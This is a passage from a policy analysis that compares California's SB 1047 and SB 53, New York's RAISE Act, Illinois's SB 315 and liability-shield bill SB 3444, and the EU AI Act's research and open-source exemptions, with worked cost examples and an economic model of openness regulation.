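| The state could fine a developer before any harm | Fines required harm or an imminent threat | Court orders to comply |
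| A new regulator would be a burden | The planned Frontier Model Division went | An existing agency and a nine-member board |
| People who fine-tune models could be liable | No developer's duties below $10 million | The original developer's responsibility for cheap copies |
| Nobody can list the right tests in advance | Details of specific tests became due before release | A testing procedure, due before training |

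Some of these objections were exaggerated. Brookings notes that the bill already said "reasonable assurance" did not mean certainty, and that perjury requires a deliberate lie. Supporters gave up little by removing these provisions. Waiting for harm before imposing a fine was a real concession, and Brookings thinks it greatly weakened the bill, because a developer that skipped its tests would have paid nothing if no harm followed.

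AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, from a group of companies and research institutions, objected that the shutdown rule would require developers to be able to halt every derivative of a model, even on other people's computers. Accountable AI's *SB 1047*, a commentary by a writer who was not opposed to all regulation, agreed that the original wording was incompatible with open models. An amendment in June limited the duty for derivatives to those the developer controlled. Wiener said in his July letter that this made the matter "crystal clear", but the duty still applied to "a covered model" without that limit until the August text added it.

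When Li's article appeared on 6 August, the bill's wording gave her fear some basis. Marcus, in *Dear Fei-Fei*, told her that the rule already exempted copies outside the developer's control, which was what Wiener had intended. In any case, she was wrong about how the rule would have worked, because a developer cannot delete weights that other people have downloaded. A strict shutdown rule would have discouraged developers from publishing new models, but it would not have removed existing ones. The final text eliminated even the risk to new releases.

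The objection to holding Heron responsible for a $5,000 fine-tune still applied after the amendments. According to Brookings, people could remove the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might therefore have found it careless to publish a model with dangerous abilities, however well the developer had trained it to refuse. To defend itself, a developer would have needed evidence of what the model could do after tampering. OpenAI produced such evidence for gpt-oss a year later, so a rich company could have met this duty. But a company that found its altered model was dangerous might have had to keep the weights private.

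Supporters saw this as the bill's purpose. Brookings adds that the bill would have made open release harder only where existing negligence law did not already require the same care. That is right in principle but understates the change. The bill would have given the Attorney General clear authority to sue, voided contract terms that passed liability on, and created years of written evidence about what each developer knew. Mowshowitz thinks this transparency was the bill's main addition to existing law.

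The changes persuaded Anthropic that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but they did not persuade most of the industry. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) told legislators that no amendments could fix the bill and that the country needed a single national approach, an objection that changing the bill's definitions could not have met.

### Why Newsom vetoed it

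Newsom (2024) gave two main reasons for vetoing the bill, one implying that it covered too few models and the other that it regulated some uses too strictly. He said that by covering only the most expensive models, the bill could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also said that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and so imposed strict standards on even basic functions when a large model performed them.

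Newsom's first reason is almost the opposite of the innovation argument, because a law that covered smaller models would have reached the universities and start-ups that Li wanted to protect and whose exemption was Wiener's best defence. His second reason is close to Ng's argument for regulating applications. He mentioned innovation several times, but he never said that the bill would end open release, and he did not discuss shutdown or modified copies. He also rejected the most general argument against regulating in advance, writing that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting and that developers must adopt safety protocols.

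The governor's description of the bill was not entirely fair. The bill's duties fell on the company that had trained a covered model, so a shop that used the model to answer customers' questions would have had none. His point about small models was better, as later evidence on fine-tuning and cheaper training confirms, but he did not propose another threshold. According to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*, Wiener complained that the governor had criticised the bill for not going far enough, among other things.

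Newsom asked a group of experts, including Li, to propose something better. Senator Wiener's office says his next bill, SB 53, builds on that work. The bill relied mainly on disclosure and dropped the requirement that developers be able to shut their models down.

### Testing the predictions

Since SB 1047 never took effect, nobody can compare research or open release before and after it. But the predictions about its effects were specific enough that other evidence could support or weaken them.

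A first step would be to count the models the bill would have covered. Wiener wrote in July 2024 that no publicly released model had used 10²⁶ operations in training. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per weight for each token of training text. By that estimate, training a model with 405 billion weights, the size of Meta's largest Llama 3.1, on 15 trillion tokens would take about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, a little over a third of the 10²⁶ threshold. Meta's release of Llama 3.1 while the bill was before the legislature is therefore weak evidence about whether the bill would have deterred open release, because a model of that size fell outside it. Later open models that passed both thresholds would be more useful cases. If there were very few, the bill could not have done much good, or much direct harm to open release, in its first years.

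Whether their developers would have stopped publishing probably depended on how much they gained from open release. Suppose Heron expects a one-in-1,000 chance each year that a court will make it pay $1 billion for harm from an open model. Its expected cost is $1 million a year, which is small compared with the $200 million it spent on training. A company that gains reputation and free improvements from open release would probably accept that cost, while one that gains almost nothing might stop, as DuPont did. Nobody knows the real probability. Internal legal advice, the price of insurance, and developers' behaviour under laws that did pass would be better evidence than the warnings companies gave while lobbying. But even if open release continues under SB 53, Lofgren's prediction about SB 1047 could still have been right, because developers' response to a disclosure law is not evidence of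 how they would react to responsibility for strangers' fine-tunes.

The claim that companies would have left California is easier to judge. According to Wiener's *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), the law would have applied to any developer doing business in the state, so moving the head office to Texas would not have avoided it. Wiener also says that people predicted an exodus over California's privacy law and that it never came. That is weaker evidence than he suggests, because an industry can grow while losing firms it would otherwise have had. The harder problem was that the Attorney General would have had little power over a foreign developer that gives its weights away and has no office or customers in California. By 2026, many of the strongest open models came from China.

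Lofgren also criticised the bill for concentrating on hypothetical risks. That objection is now much weaker for cyberattacks, because within two years of the veto an open-weight model could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks. The bill might not have prevented this, since the model's developer, Z.AI, is Chinese and would probably have faced little risk of penalties from a Californian court.

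## The state laws that passed: disclosure, audits and a rejected liability shield

A year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed its successor, SB 53. New York and Illinois followed with laws that copy much of its wording. All three require the largest developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, follow those plans, and report serious incidents. None sets a standard of care for releasing a model or forbids a dangerous release. Illinois legislators also considered a bill that would have given developers immunity from some lawsuits in return for similar disclosures.

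### What the three laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", who train general-purpose models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. This revenue test protects small companies. Unlike SB 1047, the law has no test based on training cost, so cheaper computing does not by itself exempt a model.

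A large developer must publish a framework describing how it tests for and reduces catastrophic risks and how it protects unreleased weights. When it releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state separate summaries about models it uses internally, normally every three months. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents but publish only basic facts about a model, such as its release date and intended uses.

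New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes to it, which she signed the following March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The original bill allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lowered those limits to $1 million and $3 million and brought most of the text into line with California's law. The table compares the New York and California laws with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

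| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits a year later |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Large developers file a statement with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
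| Exemption for universities | No | For academic research in New York | No |
| Exemption for open weights | No | No | No |

Each of these state laws requires a developer to warn the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only the Attorney General can sue for the fines in the table, and only large developers face them. A laboratory with $400 million in revenue that published nothing about its frontier model would break the law but face no such fine. New York's exemption for universities could matter one day, because a rich university's revenue can exceed $500 million.

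### Open weights

Under the three laws, "deploying" a model includes letting other people copy or modify it, so publishing a model's weights requires the same report as offering it as a hosted service. Developers must also describe how they protect their weights, but only those they haven't released.

Suppose Heron, an imaginary company that trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, publishes the weights, and someone spends $5,000 removing the model's refusals. California and New York count people as frontier developers only if they use, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ operations themselves, so the person who altered the model has no duties under those laws. The Illinois wording is looser but probably leads to the same result. SB 1047 would have left Heron responsible for the altered copy, whereas the new laws make nobody responsible for it. Victims can still sue under ordinary injury law.

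Heron might not have to report the harm either. One kind of reportable incident is an unauthorised modification of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, but the licence for an open model usually authorises people to modify it. Otherwise the harm must generally be catastrophic, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The laws also count a cyberattack only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a criminal used Heron's model to shut down a power grid but directed each step himself, the attack would probably fall outside the definition, however much damage it did. SB 1047 had no such limit for attacks on critical infrastructure. Leaving out attacks directed by humans is a serious omission, because the main cyber risk of open weights is that they give criminals a cheap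 tool.

Even when an incident qualifies, the developer may not hear about it. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), Hochul accepts that when an unaffiliated party has modified a model, the developer's report may describe the limits of what the developer knows. That is fair to the developer, but it means incident reports will probably reveal much less about open models than about hosted ones.

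### Promises and audits

Each law requires a large developer to comply with its own framework but sets no minimum level of safety. The state can fine Heron for failing to test what its model can do after tampering only if Heron promised to run that test. Developers therefore have a reason to promise little, though customers, journalists and rivals can notice a weak framework because the frameworks are published.

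The published frameworks could also help judges and juries decide what counts as reasonable care, as Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* points out. A developer that broke its own framework would also have broken a safety statute, and courts weigh such violations heavily in negligence cases. All three laws preserve victims' existing rights to sue. New York's also expressly lets a large developer argue that someone else caused the harm, a defence it would probably have had anyway.

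Without audits, catching a developer that breaks its promises would depend almost entirely on insiders speaking up, according to Transformer. An earlier version of SB 53 required annual audits but delayed them to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to a California Assembly analysis. The audits would have started in 2030, according to *The Safe Harbor Trap*, but an Assembly committee removed them. New York's legislature also dropped audits from an early version of the RAISE Act.

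Illinois kept the audit requirement. From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor with expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial interest in the company, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must assess the company's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. But the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and its own framework, so a company with a poor framework could pass every year by following it.

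### The Illinois shield

Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), in February 2026. Under the bill, a developer would not have been liable for "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting, without meaningful human intervention, in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill protected a developer only if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The developer also had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report on its test results.

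In April, OpenAI backed the bill. Caitlin Niedermeyer, who testified for the company, warned against "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" (PPC Land, *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*, 2026). Anthropic opposed it, and Cesar Fernandez, who handles Anthropic's relations with state governments, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (quoted in Munis, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, 2026).

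Anthropic preferred SB 3261, which would have required published safety plans and an incident reporting system. It also covered children's safety, and Munis reports that it would have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. H.B. 5044 would have gone further by treating chatbots as products and making their providers strictly liable for harm, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy group that supported the bill.

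SB 3444 never had much chance of passing intact. Cunningham himself told Politico in April that the final version was very unlikely to include sweeping relief from liability. The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that had sponsored SB 53, said 90 per cent of people it polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. As the group described it, the question left out what the companies would do in return, so the result is unsurprising.

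On 12 May OpenAI withdrew its support for the shield, according to X-Risk Daily's *OpenAI reverses course, backs mandatory third-party AI safety audits in Illinois* (2026). "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444," Niedermeyer wrote to the state senate, as quoted in Miller's *It's just a bill* (2026). She said that OpenAI had supported the bill as a step towards national standards, and that some people had mistaken its silence about the shield for an endorsement. That is hard to accept, because the bill did little except create the shield. It did not require developers to publish anything, and those that chose not to would only have lost their immunity.

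OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315. The bill began as SB 3261, according to Transformer, which Miller cites, but the final law contains none of the child-safety provisions. SB 3444 went back to the Senate's Assignments committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's legislative record, *SB3444* (2026). SB 315 passed a week later. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

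### Disclosure in exchange for immunity

Suppose a developer could spend $20 million removing dangerous biology from its training data, cutting the chance of a $2 billion disaster from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The expected harm would fall from $40 million to $10 million, so the precaution is worth its cost. Under negligence law, if victims were certain to sue and win and the developer could pay in full, a developer that skipped the precaution could expect to pay $40 million, so it would do better to spend the $20 million. Under SB 3444, a developer that had published its documents and was not reckless would pay nothing for the disaster, so it would save $20 million by skipping the precaution.

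Recklessness normally means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, so a developer that had calculated these odds and done nothing might have lost its immunity, while one that had never investigated would have been safer in court. The bill required a testing procedure, but each developer wrote its own and had to publish only a "high-level summary". A developer could skip the documents for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee any material difference in risk from one it had already evaluated.

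The threshold also created an odd incentive, because a careless developer could have faced ordinary lawsuits if its model caused 99 deaths but could have owed nothing if it caused 100. SB 3444 would have made the defendant's state of mind decisive, although the law on highly dangerous activities typically ignores it, according to Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University quoted by Munis.

One can reasonably argue for limiting liability for the largest disasters, since fear of one enormous bill can drive away useful suppliers, as it did with DuPont. But a law that removes the threat of lawsuits needs another way to make developers careful, and the only substitute in SB 3444 was paperwork.

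### What a better safe harbour would require

The immunity should depend on taking the precaution. If the developer in the example were protected only after removing the dangerous biology, skipping that step would again expose it to $40 million in expected damages. Someone other than the developer would have to write the standard, and an auditor would have to confirm that the developer had met it. For open weights, the standard should include a test of what the model can do after tampering, like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

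Any such standard would be incomplete and might be out of date within a year. The law could therefore presume that a developer who complied was careful, but let victims rebut this by showing that the developer hid a test result or ignored a cheap precaution that the standard had missed. Developers would have less certainty than under full immunity, but victims would not have to bear the losses from every mistake in the standard.

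Another option is to cap liability and require developers to insure up to the cap. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Politico, as PPC Land reports, that compulsory insurance would push insurers to work out how large the risks are. American nuclear operators already work under a similar system of strict liability and industry-funded insurance pools. The pools paid about $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, warns against copying only the financial part of that system. The nuclear industry also has strict safety regulation, based on a much better understanding of what causes accidents than exists for AI.

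Each of the laws that passed already contains a different sort of safe harbour, which lets the state accept a federal standard for incident reporting in place of its own. A developer that chooses the federal standard and then fails to meet it breaks state law. The arrangement avoids duplicate paperwork without reducing anyone's right to compensation. Illinois can accept a federal standard only if it also requires independent audits.

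### Early evidence

Only SB 53 is in force, and it has applied for less than a year. There is no official count yet of the incidents developers have reported, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law and the first anonymised summary is not due until January 2027. New York's summaries start in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

Compliance should cost little for the largest developers, which have over $500 million in revenue, and nothing for a student with a new training method. California's legislature found that major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, and SB 53 accepts the model cards that developers often publish with a release. New York and Illinois will also charge large developers for administering their laws, and audits will add to the cost in Illinois.

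SB 53 also gives developers little reason to delay a release, since it has no waiting period and they can publish the required report on the same day as the model. A company that blamed the law for a delay would need to explain which requirement it could not meet in time. Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model eleven months after the law took effect. This is some evidence that large American companies will still release open models, though it is weak if Ergo took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, the law's threshold. Because the law requires little that large developers were not already doing, both its benefits and its burdens may be hard to detect.

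### Fifty states or one

Lawyers disagree about whether these laws amount to a patchwork. Levi and colleagues, of the law firm Skadden, think they do, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them "substantially harmonized" and says that together they have created a de facto national standard. The second view fits the texts better, because the main definitions are nearly identical and a developer that reports incidents within 72 hours and hires an auditor can largely satisfy all three states. The remaining objection is political, because Illinois has in effect imposed audits on the country's largest developers although most Americans had no vote there.

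Differences between states' liability laws would be harder to manage than differences in reporting deadlines, because a company can meet the strictest deadline everywhere but cannot avoid strict liability by being careful. The provider of a hosted model could stop serving customers in Illinois if it found the state's law intolerable, but a developer that has published its weights could not keep them out of the state.

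The White House tried to limit state AI laws with a December 2025 executive order that relied on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to states' broadband funding, according to IAPP. The order could not repeal state laws, because only valid federal law can override (pre-empt) them, and Hochul still signed the RAISE Act. Federal pressure may have had some effect in Colorado. The governor there signed a scaled-back version of the state's AI law in May 2026 after federal litigation, Faegre Drinker (2026) reports.

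In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to act, arguing that "States should not be permitted to regulate AI development" because development crosses state lines and affects national security. This resembles the argument for regulating uses of AI rather than research, except that it concerns which government may make the rules. It is a good reason to pass a federal law on frontier models, but a much weaker reason to remove the state laws before that law exists.

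A bipartisan draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan in June would pre-empt state AI laws for three years and write existing federal programmes into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). By September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive November's midterm elections but thinks the elections could lead to a federal standard.

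The state laws stand for now, so developers must prepare for audits that Congress might cancel. If a three-year pre-emption covering SB 315 took effect in early 2027, it would block the audits due in 2028 and 2029. Congress would also have to decide whether to override state injury law along with the new statutes. If it overrode both without imposing federal duties, developers would get a broader shield than SB 3444 offered, without having to publish anything in return.

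## The EU AI Act: exemptions for research and open-source models

The European Union already has a single AI law for its whole market, while Congress is still debating one for the United States. The AI Act became law in August 2024 and applies to any developer that supplies the EU market, including American and Chinese companies. It has separate rules for AI systems, such as a program that ranks job applicants, and for the general-purpose models on which many systems run. The rules for systems depend mostly on how people use the systems. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, the law bans nine practices, puts heavy duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and leaves most other uses alone. The rules for models depend on what the models can do. The Act therefore regulates both applications, as Andrew Ng wanted, and the largest models, as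 SB 1047 would have done.

### Work before there is a product

The AI Act has two exclusions that protect research. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the 2026 amendments left both unchanged. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", with no time limit. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service. Because this second exclusion depends on timing, it protects companies as well as universities, however much the work costs.

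A doctoral student testing a new training method therefore has no duties under the Act. A laboratory in the middle of a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars generally has none either, whereas SB 1047 would have required it to have security measures and a written protocol before the run began. But a developer that must publish a summary of its training data at release has to keep track of the data during training. A developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold for "systemic risk", so this duty can arise during training.

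The exclusion for early development does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A university group that builds a program for reading medical scans can test it on old scans without any duties under the Act, but the exclusion would no longer apply if the group tried it in patient care. The exclusion for science would not apply either if the hospital also used the program for routine treatment, because research would no longer be its sole purpose. The developer of an ordinary chatbot is not exempt just because a chemist uses it in her research, according to a recital in the AI Act Explorer.

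A company can also leave the research stage without releasing anything, because "putting into service" includes supplying a system for the company's own use in the Union. A developer that used an unreleased system to run its Paris office would arguably have duties under the Act, though this definition would not cover the same use in California.

Publishing model weights can bring a researcher under the Act, though publishing a paper does not. A model is on the market once someone supplies it as part of a commercial activity, even for free. In guidelines issued in July 2025, the Commission counts uploading a model to a public repository as one way of placing it on the market. A student who uploads weights from a non-commercial project has a good argument that she is still outside the Act, but the argument is weaker if a company sponsors her laboratory.

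Most students' models would be too small to count as general-purpose anyway. The guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose only if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. That much computing costs about $100,000 at the price used earlier for Heron, the imaginary developer ($1 million for 10²⁴ operations).

### Regulatory sandboxes

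The Act provides regulatory sandboxes for firms that are close to having a product. In a sandbox, a developer can train and test a system under an authority's supervision, following a plan they have both agreed to. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* by Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) lists the advantages: the authority gives guidance on what the law requires, the paperwork can speed up later approval, and the developer faces no fines if it follows the plan. The authority can stop the experiment if serious risks appear, and developers still have to compensate anyone they injure.

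Spain opened the first national sandbox for high-risk systems, but most countries have been slow to set one up. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, moved the deadline for each member state to have one from August 2026 to August 2027. It also lets the Commission's AI Office run a sandbox for the whole Union, with priority for small and medium-sized firms, and allows real-world testing outside sandboxes for more kinds of product, subject to safeguards.

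Regulatory sandboxes address the complaint that vague rules discourage small firms, because an authority's advice on a specific product is more useful to a start-up than a long guideline. They offer little to students, who are already exempt, or to companies that want to publish model weights, because no authority could halt the experiment once the weights were public.

### The exemption for open-source models

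The Act has one open-source exemption for systems and another for general-purpose models. *The EU AI Act* (2024), a guide by the law firm Orrick, calls the exemption for systems "surprisingly limited". That exemption does not apply to prohibited or high-risk systems, or to systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots. Most other systems have hardly any duties under the Act, so their developers gain very little from the exemption.

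The exemption for models is more useful to developers. To qualify, a developer must let anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model, and must publish its weights, its architecture and information about how to use it. The table shows the obligations that a qualifying developer avoids.

| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
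| Give technical information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test for and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | No | No | Yes |

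The Act defines "open source" more strictly than most companies do. Under the July 2025 guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it restricts companies with many users, as Meta's Llama 3.1 licence does. A developer may include narrow safety terms, such as a ban on uses that seriously endanger the public. *Open Source and AI*, by the French consultancy inno3, also finds that the Act defines "open source" narrowly. The Act's definition is looser than the Open Source Initiative's in one respect, because a summary of the training data is enough.

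A developer also loses the exemption if it makes money from the model. Under the guidelines, this includes charging commercial users but not academics, tying the model to a paid support contract, and requiring users' personal data for access. Optional paid services are allowed if the free model works without them. The rule is a reasonable way to stop companies from avoiding paperwork by calling a commercial product open. But it is hardest on small developers that need licence fees to survive, while a large company can give a model away and earn its money elsewhere.

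### Systemic risk

The Act's open-source exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk, its term for possible large-scale harm from the most capable models. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer can try to show that its model is less capable than expected for that amount of training, and the Commission can designate a model below this threshold if it is as capable as those above it.

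The European threshold is a tenth of the one in the American state laws. The largest Llama 3.1, an openly released model trained with about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, was well above the European threshold and well below the Californian one. DeepSeek says that the model underlying DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion of its weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight for each token, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold, even though the model was close to the best in the world. The Commission's power to designate models is therefore essential if the rule is to cover developers who train capable models with less compute.

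### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

A developer who modifies another company's model may have to take on the duties of its "provider", the Act's term for the developer responsible. Under the July 2025 guidelines, this happens if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. The new provider's documentation then has to cover only its changes, unless the model has systemic risk, in which case the new provider takes on all the duties for such models.

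If the downstream developer neither knows nor can estimate how much computing the original model took, the guidelines substitute a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other models.

Heron trained its model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. A third of that is about 6.7 × 10²⁵, which would cost $67 million. If Heron keeps its figure secret, the threshold falls to 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which would cost $3.3 million. The last three columns show who would become responsible as a developer or provider.

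| Spending on fine-tuning | Operations | California's SB 1047 | EU, Heron's figure known | EU, Heron's figure unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 5 × 10²¹ | No | No | No |
| $12 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | No | No | Yes |
| $40 million | 4 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No | Yes |
| $70 million | 7 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The test spares hobbyists and almost every start-up, and the Commission itself expected few modifications to meet the threshold. But a downstream developer's duties can depend on whether a different company published a compute figure, which is hard to justify. The test also measures how much computing a modification uses rather than how dangerous it is, so a person who spends $5,000 removing Heron's safeguards has no duties under it. Heron would still have to consider such tampering when assessing its own model's risks, because training that model took far more than 10²⁵ operations.

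### An economic model of the decision to open

A stricter definition of "open source" might lead developers to release more or to give up on the exemption. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a game between the developer of a general-purpose model and a specialist that fine-tunes it for one industry.

The regulator moves first by choosing how open a model must be to count as open source, *t*, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a penalty, *p*, for models that fall short. The penalty stands for the cost of the duties that open models escape. The two companies then bargain over *s*, the developer's share of revenue from a closed model. Next the developer chooses how open to make the model, *w*. Finally the specialist decides how much to improve it, from a starting performance *a* to a final performance *b*. Revenue equals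 final performance. The payoffs are:

- Developer: (*rw* + *s*(1 − *w*))*b* − *aw* − *cb*(1 − *w*), less *p* if *w* is below *t*
- Specialist: (1 − *s*(1 − *w*))*b* − (*b* − *a*)²/*w* − *cbw*

As the developer opens the model, it gives up revenue but gains reputation, *r*. It pays *aw* to document and release the model safely, but it saves on running costs, *c*, because users run open models themselves. A more open model is cheaper for the specialist to improve. The specialist's best choice is *b* = *a* + *w*(1 − *s*(1 − *w*) − *cw*)/2, so it barely improves a model that is almost closed.

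If a strong model has *a* = 1, *r* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.01, and the revenue split is fixed at one half, the developer keeps the model closed without regulation and gets 0.49. A penalty of 0.4 reduces this to 0.09.

| Openness required | Developer's payoff if it complies | Payoff if it stays closed and pays | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.11 | 0.09 | Complies |
| 0.6 | −0.28 | 0.09 | Stays closed |

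Here the stricter definition produces a less open model. Raising the penalty would not help, because with a penalty above 0.49 the developer would do better to release nothing.

The results differ for weak models. In one of Qiu and colleagues' examples, where *a* = 0.1, a requirement of 0.6 and a penalty of only 0.05 leave both companies better off. The developer's payoff rises from 0.048 to 0.058 and the specialist's from 0.048 to 0.109, because the specialist now improves the model a great deal. The developer would not have opened the model voluntarily, but the threat of a penalty changes the bargain and raises its share of the closed revenue from 53 to 97 per cent.

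The paper also gives a general formula for the smallest penalty that works, *p* = *t*(*s* + *a*/*b* − *r* − *c*)*b*. The formula assumes that final performance is the same whether the model is open or closed, which contradicts the rest of the analysis. For the weak model, it gives a minimum penalty of about 0.195, although 0.05 is enough in the paper's example. Comparing the developer's two payoffs directly, with its share fixed at 97 per cent, gives a minimum of about 0.035. The formula is less misleading for strong models because the specialist improves them by a smaller proportion.

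The results depend on other assumptions too. Qiu and colleagues put every kind of openness on one scale, include only one developer and one specialist, and assume that more openness and better performance are generally good. They acknowledge that a regulator would also have to consider safety. Because the game has no competing developers, it cannot represent a company that publishes a strong model to win users from a competitor, which may be partly why Chinese developers publish theirs.

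This analysis suggests that the AI Act's exemption gives developers of the strongest models almost no reason to release them openly. These developers would give up the most revenue, and the exemption would not reduce their obligations for models above the systemic-risk threshold. It is more likely to influence developers of smaller models, although a competent developer would have written most of the exempted documents anyway.

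### What changed in 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is larger. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. National authorities also began enforcing other parts of the Act on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

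The duties for high-risk systems were also due to begin that day, but the Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The official reason was that the technical standards were not ready. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research briefing, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by the time of the briefing's October 2026 update.

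The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. A cautious firm would have spent those months preparing for duties that were then postponed. Vinals Musquera and Brennen blame this sort of uncertainty for discouraging investment. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the changes more cosmetic than real because they delay the Act's requirements for high-risk systems without reducing them. That is a little harsh, since the Omnibus also simplified some duties for smaller firms, but the main requirements will still take effect later.

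One change made the Act stricter for open release. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Open-source systems are not exempt. The ban covers systems intended to generate such material, as well as systems for which it is a foreseeable and reproducible result and whose provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The recitals mention cleaning the training data and training the system to refuse, and under them what counts as reasonable depends partly on whether the release is open.

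The ban addresses the clearest documented harm from open models. But it requires providers to guard only against foreseeable ways around their safeguards that need no "significant technical modification", and offenders usually use altered copies. It also applies to systems, so model weights released without software to run them may fall outside it. The Act's new rule also makes it illegal to use any system to make the material it covers, though this mostly repeats the criminal law.

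### Who signed the Code of Practice

Developers can show that they meet the model duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. Özcan and colleagues explain that, for open-weight models, the Code emphasises safeguards before release, documentation and warnings to downstream users, because developers cannot easily monitor these models after release.

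In August 2025, the Commission's list of signatories to the Code included Mistral, Google, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI, which all publish open weights. Amazon and Anthropic also signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were not on the list.

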